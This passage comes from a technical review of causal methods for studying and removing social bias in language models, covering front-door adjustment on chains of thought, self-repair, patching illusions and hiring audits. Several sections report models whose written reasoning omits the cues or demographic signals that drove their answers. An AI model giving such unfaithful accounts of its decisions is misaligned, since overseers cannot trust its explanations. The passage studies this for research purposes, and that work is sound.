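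error ≤ ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

The last two terms can be estimated from the data, but C_Y, C_D and ρ cannot. C_Y and C_D describe how much the missing variables would add to predictions of the outcome and of the weights, respectively, and ρ describes how closely those two contributions are related. If the missing variables are irrelevant to either the outcome or the weights, the bound is zero. If C_Y and C_D both double, the bound quadruples. Lin and colleagues get a plausible range for C_Y, C_D and ρ by comparing them with the influence of observed variables. A similar calculation would help readers judge the toxicity result.

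### Adjusting for a confounder that nobody has measured

Weighting by topic requires a record of the topic. *Front-door adjustment*, another of Pearl's methods, can sometimes correct for an unrecorded confounder by using a mediator. In the textbook illustration, an unknown gene makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer, and smoking itself causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs.

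Let X be smoking, R tar and A cancer. P(A | X) is the cancer rate among people who happen to smoke, while P(A | do(X)) is the rate if somebody made everyone smoke. The front-door formula computes the second from ordinary data:

P(A | do(X)) = sum over r of P(r | X) × [ sum over x′ of P(A | r, x′) × P(x′) ]

The part in square brackets is the effect of tar, averaged over smokers and non-smokers in their usual proportions. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models*, list the conditions, which in less technical terms are:

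1. Every causal path from X to A passes through R.
2. X and R have no unmeasured common cause.
3. Apart from R's own effect on A, any link between the two runs through X, so holding X fixed removes it.

Suppose half the population smokes, and 80% of smokers but only 20% of non-smokers have tar in their lungs. The cancer rates are:

| | No tar | Tar |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 10% | 20% |
| Smokers | 30% | 40% |

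The raw rates are 38% for smokers and 12% for non-smokers, a gap of 26 points. Averaged over both groups, the rate is 30% with tar and 20% without. If everyone smoked, the rate would be 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 20% = 28%, and if nobody smoked, it would be 22%. By the formula, smoking therefore accounts for 6 points of the gap and the gene for the other 20.

The table would be the same if there were no such gene and smoking caused those 20 points through a route other than tar. The true effect would then be 26 points, but the formula would still give 6. The formula's answer is therefore correct only if the first condition holds, which these data cannot test.

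### Written reasoning as the mediator

Language models often write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, which specialists call a *chain of thought*. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Prompting*, treat this text as R, the prompt as X and the answer as A. The unmeasured confounder is whatever bias the model absorbed from its training data. Their method needs no access to activations or probabilities:

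1. The model writes 40 chains of thought for a question.
2. An algorithm sorts them into eight groups of similar chains. The size of a group divided by 40 is the estimate of P(r | X).
3. For the most typical chain in each group, the method finds training questions with similar faulty reasoning and shows the model the faulty and the correct versions. The model then improves its chain and answers, ten times over.
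4. Each answer's score is its share of the ten answers multiplied by the size of the group, added up over the groups. The answer with the highest score wins.

If 10 of 40 chains form a group that leads to "yes" in four of ten answers, that group adds 10/40 × 4/10 = 0.1 to the score for "yes".

The natural comparison is majority voting, where the model also writes 40 chains and the most common answer is chosen. With Llama 3, the causal method raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 82.4% to 88.0%. For three language tasks, Zhang and colleagues also used adversarial tests, which change the texts so that familiar shortcuts fail. In the sentiment task, for example, a test might add negative remarks to a laptop review about features other than the one in question.

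| Task | Ordinary test, voting → causal | Adversarial test, voting → causal |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 80.6% → 79.8% | 73.5% → 78.7% |
| Inference | 76.2% → 76.7% | 57.2% → 58.6% |
| Fact-checking | 93.4% → 95.4% | 79.1% → 82.3% |

Accuracy improved more on the adversarial tests, as expected if the model relied less on shortcuts. None of the tests measures social bias, although the paper's stated aim is "debiasing".

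These scores also depend on a threshold that has little to do with the theory. The method can leave a question to ordinary voting if the first answers agree well enough, and Zhang and colleagues report results for whichever threshold worked best for each model and dataset. On the three language tasks, applying the adjustment to every question made Llama 3 considerably worse. They explain that the faulty and corrected examples usually have opposite answers, which makes the model more likely to change correct answers. So the examples themselves influence the answer, and may also account for some of the gains. Extra computation is a less likely explanation, since the method also beat voting when both used the same amount of computation.

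### Later versions

Zhao and colleagues point out that questions often come with supporting documents, which can influence both the question and the reasoning and so violate the second condition. Their *conditional* version adjusts for the documents by replacing important names in them with invented ones and checking whether the reasoning and the answer change. On four question-answering datasets, Llama 3's answers exactly matched the reference answer 36.3% of the time with voting, 37.9% with Causal Prompting and 40.6% with the conditional version. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 45.3%, 46.3% and 48.4%.

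*Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses either the standard or the conditional version, depending on the type of question, and replaces full chains of thought with short sketches to save computation. With GPT-3.5, the method scored higher than Causal Prompting on questions that require several documents (61.3% against 57.1% on one dataset) but lower on school mathematics (81.5% against 84.2%).

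Their baselines make the larger gains hard to interpret. They report 30.8% for majority voting on school mathematics with Llama 3.1, where Zhang and colleagues had reported 82.4% with the older Llama 3. Their test of the weighting step is more informative. With GPT-3.5, the full method beat voting by 19.5 points on school mathematics, and removing the causal weights reduced that gain by only 2.9 points. On the dataset with several documents, removing the weights reduced a 6.6-point gain by 5.4 points. The weights seem to help, but on some tasks most of the improvement comes from other parts of the procedure.

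*Causal Prompting for Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a third method, which applies front-door adjustment to sentences that express an opinion without an obviously negative word, such as "The wait time was endless". It also outperformed voting and other prompting methods, particularly on adversarial tests.

### A fixed prompt has nothing to average over

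Ren and colleagues say that the standard formula does not apply as it stands, because it averages over values of X, the prompt, which is fixed here. Zhao and colleagues and Li, Xu and colleagues respond by deleting the sum over prompts.

This deletion removes the part of the formula that deals with the hidden confounder. In the smoking example, it would mean using only the smokers' cancer rates at each level of tar, which gives 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 30% = 38%, the same as the raw figure. In the conditional version, the remaining formula is an ordinary adjustment for the documents and leaves the model's internal bias in place. Zhao and colleagues also replace the probability of an answer with the share of answers that change when the documents change. The resulting method isn't front-door adjustment, though it may be a good way to find reasoning that relies on the documents.

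A more basic problem with the diagram is that the model's training can't affect the prompt, because whoever types the prompt sets it. The model's answers, including the stereotypes in them, are therefore already the effect of the prompt. What these papers call a confounder seems to be a fault in how the model gets from prompt to answer. Their methods may still improve accuracy, but the theory doesn't explain why.

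*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) draws an analogy between front-door adjustment and reasoning before answering, but doesn't attempt the adjustment. The adjustment would need the logical structure of the problem as its mediator, and nobody observes that structure. The written chain of thought may not reflect it.

### Does the answer depend only on the reasoning?

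Even with a suitable confounder, the first condition would require the written reasoning to carry the whole effect of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues themselves give a reason to doubt that it does. They attribute bias partly to models following an implicit conclusion instead of their written reasoning, which would be a path around the mediator. They also concede that bias may affect the reasoning, which would violate the second condition. They set this aside because, in their examples, the model reasons correctly and goes wrong only at the last step. But a wrong answer after correct reasoning suggests that something other than the reasoning influenced the answer.

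*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) tests the condition most directly. It adds a hint about the answer to the prompt and calculates the hint's natural direct and indirect effects, with the chain of thought as the mediator. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Llama 3.3 70B had a clear indirect effect on both datasets, sometimes larger than the direct one. When the hint was in the question's metadata, the direct effect was usually larger. In Qwen3 32B, the metadata hint had a negative indirect effect, meaning that the reasoning worked against the hint. The written reasoning therefore matters but doesn't carry the whole effect, and its share changes with the model and the hint.

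Other experiments interfere with the reasoning itself. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) corrupts one step in a chain of thought, cuts off everything after it and makes the model continue from there. It finds that the influence of the chain of thought depends on how difficult the task is. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) works with features inside the model and finds that they have similar effects whether or not the model reasons first, so the model may be able to reach the answer either way.

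*Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) turns the question into a score. It compares how much the output suffers when an experimenter disturbs the reasoning tokens and when the experimenter disturbs control tokens:

mediation index = (drop from reasoning tokens − drop from control tokens) / (sum of the two drops)

The paper sets the index to zero if the result is negative or both drops are tiny. With drops of 0.3 and 0.1, the index is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. The paper calls the remaining 0.5 "bypass". Any drop from the control tokens lowers the index, so bypass isn't the share of the effect that avoids the reasoning.

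For social bias, the evidence is less direct. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that bias in the reasoning and bias in the answer correlated at less than 0.6 in most cases. Noisy measurements could partly explain why the correlations were not higher. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for demographic and other influences that models never mention in their reasoning. It found as many in a model trained to reason as in one built on the same base without that training. In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Chua and Evans, reasoning models acknowledged artificial hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for other models.

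A bias can act through a model's written reasoning even when it isn't stated there. For example, a model might never refer to an applicant's gender, yet focus on a woman's career gaps but a man's achievements. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews similar cases, in which a cue pushes models towards a wrong answer and they write a plausible argument for it. It reports that such cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36%, and that models almost never mentioned the cues' influence.

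Front-door adjustment would leave this kind of bias in place, because it keeps whatever passes through the mediator. A researcher can find out which route a bias takes by setting the reasoning directly. This involves having a model write out its reasoning about a résumé under one name and rate it, inserting that reasoning after the same résumé under another name, and comparing the ratings. If the ratings differ, the name affects the rating by a route other than the written reasoning. If they match, but each name normally leads to different reasoning and a different rating, the bias passes through the reasoning.

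## Tests of whether the located pathway is the real one

Setting a component's activation directly avoids the confounding that statistical adjustment has to correct, but the result can still be misleading. Other components may respond to the intervention and hide the effect of the one under study, or a patch may open a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Most experiments on these problems test how models recall facts or names. They use the same kinds of intervention as the bias studies but don't measure bias.

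### When other components compensate

Suppose two attention heads respond to jobs stereotyped as female, and each produces a signal of 1 for "nurse" and 0 for a neutral word. The model's preference for "she" is the larger of the two signals, Y = max(H₁, H₂).

| Run | H₁ | H₂ | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral word | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral word, H₁ patched to its value for "nurse" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Nurse" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
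| "Nurse", H₁ removed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Nurse", both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Patching either head alone into the neutral prompt produces the whole effect, but removing either head alone from the nurse prompt changes nothing. Each head therefore has a pure indirect effect of 1 and a total indirect effect of 0. An engineer who ranked heads by patching would find both, but if they switched off only the top one, the bias would not fall.

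In this example, H₂ has the same output whether or not H₁ is removed. In real models, later components often change their output when an earlier one is removed, which researchers call *self-repair*. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured the *logit* of the model's top answer, which is the answer's score before the model converts scores into probabilities.

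If no later layer responded, the top answer's logit would fall by the amount the attention layer had added to it. For attention layers in the middle of the model, however, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the loss. Sometimes a later attention layer added more than before. Late feedforward blocks, which normally lower the logit, also lowered it less. This model was trained without *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network during training and which earlier researchers had suspected of causing this compensation.

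Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same phenomenon for single attention heads on ordinary text, in several model families. The repair was usually partial and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so the model predicted better without the head.

They attribute up to about 30% of self-repair to normalisation, the rescaling step that the formula for the running sum left out. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the sum by a measure of its size. Removing a head tends to make the sum smaller, so the transformer divides by a smaller number, which enlarges the contributions of everything that remains. Suppose the correct word has a logit of 10, of which one head supplies 0.5. Without the head, 9.5 remains, and if normalisation enlarges this by 2%, the logit is 9.69. The head then appears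 to contribute 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has compensated for its removal.

### Finding the backups

One remedy is to remove the components already found and search again. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried this on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small correctly continues with "Mary". Earlier work identified three heads that copy the right name to the output and eight backup heads. Removing the first three lowers the correct name's lead over the other name by only 0.28, from 2.57.

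Their method ablates every remaining head under two conditions:

score of a head = effect of ablating it after removing the main heads − effect of ablating it with the main heads in place

In the earlier example, with H₁ as the main head, H₂ scores 1 − 0 = 1. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores 0. Scoring the 141 remaining heads of GPT-2 small takes 284 runs per text.

Gong and colleagues scored each method by how often it ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head, where guessing would score 0.5. Their method scored 0.941, compared with 0.603 for ablating heads one at a time in the intact model and 0.665 for the best of three gradient-based methods. These older methods weren't designed for this task, since they identify heads that matter in the intact model, where the backups do little. But most bias studies rely on this kind of search. The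 new method works only if the engineer has already found the right main heads. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, its score fell to 0.40.

### Backups or counterweights?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute the idea that backup components stay inactive until another component fails. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* examines four models that judge whether statements are true or false. In each, one or two neurons carry more than half of the total effect on the verdict, and some later components constantly counteract them. Removing the main neurons removes what these *counterweights* respond to, so they stop counteracting, which looks like a repair.

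To test this, Ahmad and colleagues changed the main neurons' activation in steps. They call the size of the change the dose, λ. At λ = 1 a neuron keeps its normal activation, at λ = −1 it takes the one from the matching statement with the opposite answer, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between. They propose that a later component's contribution follows a straight line:

contribution = own part + γ × λ

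If the component's own part is 1 and γ = −2 (invented numbers), it contributes −1 in normal use, 1 at the halfway point and 3 after the full swap. Someone who saw only the first and last values might conclude that the component had changed from opposing the answer to supporting it to compensate for the swap, although the same rule produces all three values.

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the response at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range. This rules out an abrupt switch in most cases, though a gentle curve might fit as well as a line. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten testable heads followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

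Removing bias is different when a head has a counterweight than when it has a dormant backup. If the head adds 1 to a stereotype score and the counterweight subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head stops both and lowers the score by only 0.3. This is a fair estimate of the head's net effect in ordinary use. If the head has a dormant backup, the stereotype survives because the backup takes over, and the engineer has to remove the backup too.

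Gong and colleagues showed that the heads they found compensate for the loss of the main heads. When they removed the main heads but froze the others at their normal outputs, the correct name's lead fell sharply. This doesn't settle the dispute, because some heads may normally push against the correct name and push less once the main heads are removed. Freezing those heads would prevent that change too.

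Both processes may occur in the same model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) divides self-repair in Llama 3.1 8B into the release of suppression, a response from backups, and normalisation. It also reports pruning half of the eligible heads in models of different sizes, including many of those most important for retrieving information. Self-repair was weaker in the larger models, so pruning that looks harmless in a small model may do more damage in a large one.

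### Whether the location predicts where to edit

Even a correct location may be a poor guide to where an edit will work. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, gave correctly. They located each fact by *causal tracing*, the noise-and-repair procedure that Yahia and colleagues later used for bias. They then used a method called ROME to change the weights of one layer so that the model would give a false answer, for example that a university in Madrid is in Sweden.

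If location mattered, edits to a layer would work best for the facts that tracing had placed there. But the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, where ROME normally edits, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

ROME's average success score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little to predict there. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact, which is closer to removing a stereotype. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

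Tracing shows where a model holds information about a fact during normal use, but this doesn't establish where an edit would change the answer. One explanation is that the model builds up this information over many layers, so a strong edit at one layer can override what the others contribute.

Average results can look better than results for single facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares whole ranges of layers in LLaDA and Dream, two models that generate text by filling in masked words. In LLaDA, the layers with the largest tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, edits worked across a wider range of layers and the correlation was only 0.33. Two other localisation methods agreed closely with tracing in both models (0.90 to 0.98), so agreement between methods doesn't establish that the layers they find are the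 best ones to edit.

### Why chosen components sometimes beat random ones

These results seem to conflict with the experiments on word overlap and on the profession classifier, where switching off chosen components worked much better than switching off random ones.

An experiment by Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, suggests an explanation. They tried to make Alpaca-7B answer more truthfully by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. They chose the heads whose outputs best allowed a probe to tell true answers from false ones. Their first edit added a fixed vector to each head's output, pointing from the average output for false answers towards the average for true ones. This edit clearly worked better on the chosen heads than on random heads, many of which had no noticeable effect when edited.

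Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. Editing the chosen heads now worked about as well as training the whole model, but editing 16 random heads often did just as well. The chosen heads' success is therefore weak evidence that they control truthfulness, though it would normally look like excellent evidence. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five could each match training the whole model, and none of the five had stood out in the probes.

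The simple edit had favoured the chosen heads partly because the same activations determined both the choice of heads and the vector to add. Training can teach almost any head to steer the output, whatever that head already does. Masking can't build new behaviour in this way, so a difference between masking chosen and random components is better evidence about location than a successful retraining. This may be why the masking comparison was so clear for word overlap, whereas retraining ten chosen heads in GPT-2 clearly beat retraining random heads on only one of three bias tests.

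This experiment doesn't directly test mediation analysis, because its probes measured information rather than indirect effects. It does show that lower bias after retraining is weak evidence that the retrained part was the source. The original pathway could still be intact and affect other kinds of prompts, though this might not matter to an engineer who only wants a lower score.

### Patches that create a pathway

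Patching can also put a model into a state that no text would produce. Rushing and Nanda point out that models aren't trained to handle such states, so a model's response may reveal little about how it behaves in normal use. The neurons that Yan and colleagues selected are an extreme case, with a joint effect far above the total effect.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a less obvious version of the problem. It can arise when an experimenter patches a single direction in activation space instead of a whole component. They illustrate it with a tiny network that has three hidden units:

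h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The output always equals the input, and only h₃ carries the signal. The unit h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The unit h₂ could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always 0.

If we run the model on x = 1 and patch in h₃ from x = 5, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output is 5, as expected. Suppose we instead patch only the direction that points equally along h₁ and h₂. The sum h₁ + h₂ is 1 in the original run and 5 in the other, so the patch adds 2 to each unit. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This looks like a successful patch of h₃, but it works only because the difference in h₁ has pushed h₂ to a value it never normally takes.

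This illusion can arise in feedforward blocks because many dimensions of their activation space are disconnected from the output. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the name task, using pairs of sentences that differ only in which name comes first. A successful patch makes the model prefer the wrong name. They trained one direction to do this in the layer 8 feedforward block and another in the running sum after layer 8. They then repeated each patch without the disconnected part of the direction as a check.

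| What they patched | Fall in the correct name's lead | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feedforward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the running sum | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the running sum kept most of its effect in the check, but the direction in the feedforward block lost most of its effect. Makelov and colleagues also showed that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to making a small edit to the weights. An edit could therefore change a fact through a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact, which would help explain the results of Hase and colleagues.

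### The reply to Makelov and colleagues

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that the check would also reject correct explanations. Wu and colleagues applied it to h₃, the unit that really carries the signal in the tiny network. Part of the h₃ direction is disconnected in the mathematical sense, because raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output the same. They calculate that the patch gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5 when this part is removed, so the check would classify h₃ as an illusion.

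The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the remaining vector at its shortened length. Rescaling it to length 1, as a patch along a direction normally requires, gives an output of 5 for both h₃ and the illusory direction. Without rescaling, the illusory direction gives 2.6 and does better than h₃. Either way, the check can't tell the two apart in this network. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial there, because describing the hidden units with different axes would swap the roles. Their stronger evidence comes from GPT-2.

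Wu and colleagues dispute that evidence too. They think a direction that flips only 4.2% of answers has not captured anything, and they cite an experiment of their own where the figure was around 85%. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure how much the lead falls, because several components often share a signal. Three components that each removed nearly half of the lead could together change the answer, though none could alone.

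The result for the whole block seems more informative than either measure. Patching the whole block slightly increased the correct name's lead, so the block as a whole was not passing on the information the patch was meant to transfer. The single direction has its effect only when the patch separates it from the rest of the block. Wu and colleagues would call this a fact about the network's geometry, not an illusion. For removing bias, that label matters less than whether the pathway is active in normal use, and comparing a direction with its whole component is a quick way to check.

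### Removing a signal or reversing it

The value that replaces an activation also affects the result. Researchers set a component to zero, to an average, or to its value on another text, and often treat these as alternative ways of removing it. Ahmad and colleagues show that these interventions can differ greatly in strength.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on one text of a minimal pair and 2 on the other, and its average over a larger dataset is 1. For the first text, the doses are:

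| Replacement | Neuron's activation | Dose λ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 |
| Midpoint of the pair | 3 | 0 |
| Value from the other text | 2 | −1 |
| Average over the dataset | 1 | −2 |
| Zero | 0 | −3 |

Only the midpoint removes the difference between the two texts. Setting this neuron to zero moves its activation well past its value on the other text, whereas for a neuron with activations of 1 and −1, zero is the midpoint. Zero ablation can therefore rank some neurons higher because it changes them more, even if they are no more important to the bias.

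The value that replaces a component's output also affects normalisation. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda examined the 2% of words to which the head contributed most. Normalisation enlarged the remaining signals on 90.66% of these words when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, on 98.75% when they used an average, and on all of them when they used zero. They recommend either freezing the normalisation step during the experiment or avoiding zero ablation. Another option is to patch only the path under study instead of the whole component.

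Normalisation may matter less for other tasks and models. In Ahmad and colleagues' true-or-false experiments, it explained at most 4.5% of the repair they checked.

### Information about identity that a model barely uses

Interventions can also show that a model makes little use of information it clearly has. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) studied this by having Mistral-7B predict how different groups of Americans answer survey questions. The prompts described people by two attributes, such as race and religion or age and political party, in 169 combinations. Group identity should influence the answers in this task, so ignoring it would make the model inaccurate rather than fair.

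Robbani measured how far apart the groups' real answers were in Pew surveys and how far apart the groups were in each attention head's activations. In one head in layer 11, the correlation between the two sets of distances was between 0.33 and 0.67 for all six pairs of attributes. The head therefore represents groups with similar opinions in similar ways, at least roughly.

The model's answers hardly reflected this. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved the predicted answers by about 0.004 on average, which is under 2% of the average prediction error of about 0.37. In a version of the model trained to follow instructions, the shift was 3.9% of the error. The shift was nearly ten times as large for education and income as for religion and party. Robbani measured only the probabilities of multiple-choice letters, and identity might matter more when the model writes freely.

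Patching that one head never produced a significant shift towards the other group's real answers. For race and religion, it moved predictions slightly but consistently in the wrong direction. Patching all 32 heads in layer 11 had a clear effect for only one pair of attributes, race and political ideology. This was one of the pairs for which the activations matched real opinions least closely, so an engineer who chose components to patch by how faithfully they represent identity would probably have chosen others.

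Each patch covered only one layer, and Robbani acknowledges that other layers may have supplied the same information and hidden an effect. But this can't explain why replacing the whole identity had so little influence, because that replacement changes the input to every layer at once.

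## Tests on other tasks and in realistic decisions

Retraining a few attention heads in GPT-2 improved its scores on some bias tests but not on others, and most of those tests used short, artificial sentences. Someone who wants to use a model to screen job applications or read medical notes needs to know whether a better score on such a test means the model will treat people more fairly in that task.

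### Bias scores and bias in use

An early study compared bias in *word embeddings* with bias in the systems trained on them. Word embeddings give each word one fixed vector and were a common input to language systems before transformers. Researchers usually measured their bias with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which checks, for example, whether male names are closer to career words and female names closer to family words. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) deliberately made embeddings more or less biased, then used them to train hundreds of systems that either resolved pronouns or detected hate speech. They measured each system's bias as the difference in its precision or recall between groups.

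WEAT scores clearly rose with the bias of the finished systems only in pronoun resolution, and only with one of the two kinds of embedding. In English hate speech detection, WEAT scores and bias in recall moved in the same direction when the researchers adjusted the finished embeddings, but in opposite directions when they rebalanced the training text.

*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) refined this conclusion by repeating the comparison with words taken from the application tests. WEAT scores then correlated moderately to highly with bias in pronoun resolution, but little or not at all with bias in hate speech detection. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) describes a similar problem in language models. A measure of internal bias correlated strongly with bias in an application when both were measured on the same dataset, but explained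 only 2.5% of the variation when the internal measure used Winobias instead. Internal scores may therefore predict little about bias except on closely matching text.

Recent models show the same gap between what they associate with a name and how they treat the person. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* covers eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The models first divided 100 points between levels of social status for each Chilean surname, then scored otherwise identical applicants with those surnames. Gemini gave elite surnames 62.1 more high-status points than common ones, but the applicants' scores differed by only 0.01 points. Llama 4 Maverick had a much weaker association, at 7 points, yet it was the only model with a statistically detectable preference for elite surnames, and that preference was tiny. The correlation between association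 and preference across the models was 0.20, but with only eight models, this estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate relationship.

### What debiasing changed inside a model

Researchers can also use mediation analysis to examine a model after an attempt to debias it. Jeoung and Diesner (2022), in *What Changed?*, did this with GPT-2 small and BERT. They applied two debiasing methods that Webster and colleagues had tested, swapping gendered words in the training text and increasing dropout during training, and then fine-tuned the models to detect toxic comments.

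The table shows three measures of gender bias for GPT-2. On CrowS-Pairs, 50% means no preference for stereotypes. SEAT extends WEAT to whole sentences. Here it measures the association between gender and mathematics or the arts, and zero means no association. The total effect is measured on profession prompts like those of Vig and colleagues.

| Version of GPT-2 small | CrowS-Pairs | SEAT | Total effect |
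|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.9% | −0.02 | 2.87 |
| Swapped text | 55.0% | 0.86 | 2.05 |
| More dropout | 57.6% | 0.85 | 1.86 |
| Original, then toxicity training | 47.7% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Swapped text, then toxicity training | 50.0% | 0.70 | 0.12 |

Training on swapped text improved the CrowS-Pairs score and lowered the total effect, but it also created a strong association on SEAT where there had been almost none. The published CrowS-Pairs percentages fit a test of 262 sentence pairs, so the number of stereotypical choices fell by only five. Jeoung and Diesner suggest that SEAT may give a different result because it relies on names, while the debiasing methods focus on pronouns. They recommend testing any debiasing method on more than one measure.

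The most striking change is the 96% fall in the total effect after toxicity training, even without debiasing. Jeoung and Diesner interpret this as lower sensitivity to gender bias, but training GPT-2 as a classifier may instead have damaged its ability to predict pronouns. As in the nurse example, even an unbiased model should have a large total effect. A value of 0.12 means that replacing "engineer" with "woman" raised the ratio of "she" to "he" by only 12%.

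The neurons with the largest indirect effects were mostly in the first two layers, counting the word vectors as a layer, and toxicity training changed these layers most. Jeoung and Diesner suggest that gender bias may originate there. But the neurons may have stopped responding to the word "woman", which would lower their indirect effects without making the model fairer.

Training also changed which layers contained the most influential attention heads. They were in layer 0 of the original model, in layers 1 and 5 after training on swapped text, and in layer 10 after toxicity training. Ordinary post-training had left the pathways in newer models mostly unchanged, but an engineer who fine-tunes a model for a very different task may need to repeat the search.

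Jeoung and Diesner compared the classifiers' overall accuracy, but not how often the classifiers wrongly flagged comments about women and about men, so their study doesn't show whether debiasing made toxicity detection fairer.

### Recovering what was removed

A debiasing method can also lower a bias score by removing only the part of the bias that the score measures. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined two methods for word embeddings that define a word's bias by its position along the direction from "she" to "he". One of them removes that part of each vector:

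debiased vector = w − (w · g) × g

Here w is the original vector, g is the gender direction with length 1, and w · g is the word's position along g. After this step, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he". But it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", because the similarities between these words hardly change.

To measure how much gender information remained after debiasing, Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 words with the strongest gender associations before debiasing. They trained a classifier on the debiased vectors of 1,000 of these words to predict whether each of the other 4,000 had originally leaned male or female. It was right for 88.88% of the words, compared with 98.25% before debiasing. For the other method, which tries to concentrate gender in one removable number in each vector during training, accuracy was 96.53%, compared with 98.65% for ordinary embeddings.

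A résumé classifier trained on past hiring decisions could use this information to learn to prefer words associated with men, even if no single word is closer to "he" than to "she".

Recent models can also recover protected attributes from anonymised résumés. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) made 4,000 versions of 100 neutral résumés, varying details such as languages, hobbies and volunteering to suggest four ethnicities and two genders in Singapore. The 18 models tested identified these attributes well and favoured markers associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Asking for an explanation sometimes seemed to make the bias worse. Scores hardly differed in the similar experiment by Chen and Xiao, but Tan and colleagues also had models choose between two candidates, which may reveal preferences too small to show up when candidates are scored separately.

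### Hiring with realistic details

Earlier audits suggested that a simple instruction not to discriminate could nearly eliminate race and gender gaps in hiring. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such an instruction still worked when the prompt resembled a real hiring task. They used 111 real information technology résumés, changed only the name to suggest another race or gender, and added one of four instructions against bias. Some prompts also described the employer's location and culture, using text from its careers page, or asked the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

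In the simple version, the racial gap in interview rates was at most about two percentage points in all four open models. With a description of Meta added, Mistral Small favoured Black candidates by 11 points, despite the same instructions. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash also developed racial gaps, of 6 to 9 points. Every gap favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Deleting phrases about diversity from the description of Meta made little difference.

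Having the model reason before answering removed the racial gap in the Meta test, but asking for only the top 10% brought it back. In 63 cases, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when only the demographic signal changed, yet its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

These results make a single-prompt test hard to trust. Someone who tried only the simple prompt, or only the Meta prompt with reasoning, would have concluded that the instructions worked.

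### Editing race and gender directions

Karvonen and Marks then changed the activations of the open models while they ran. They took the average activation for each group on an artificial dataset and used the difference between the averages as a race or gender direction, after rescaling each number by how much it normally varies. At every layer and every token, they moved the activation to the midpoint between the two groups:

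edited activation = v − (v · u − b) × u

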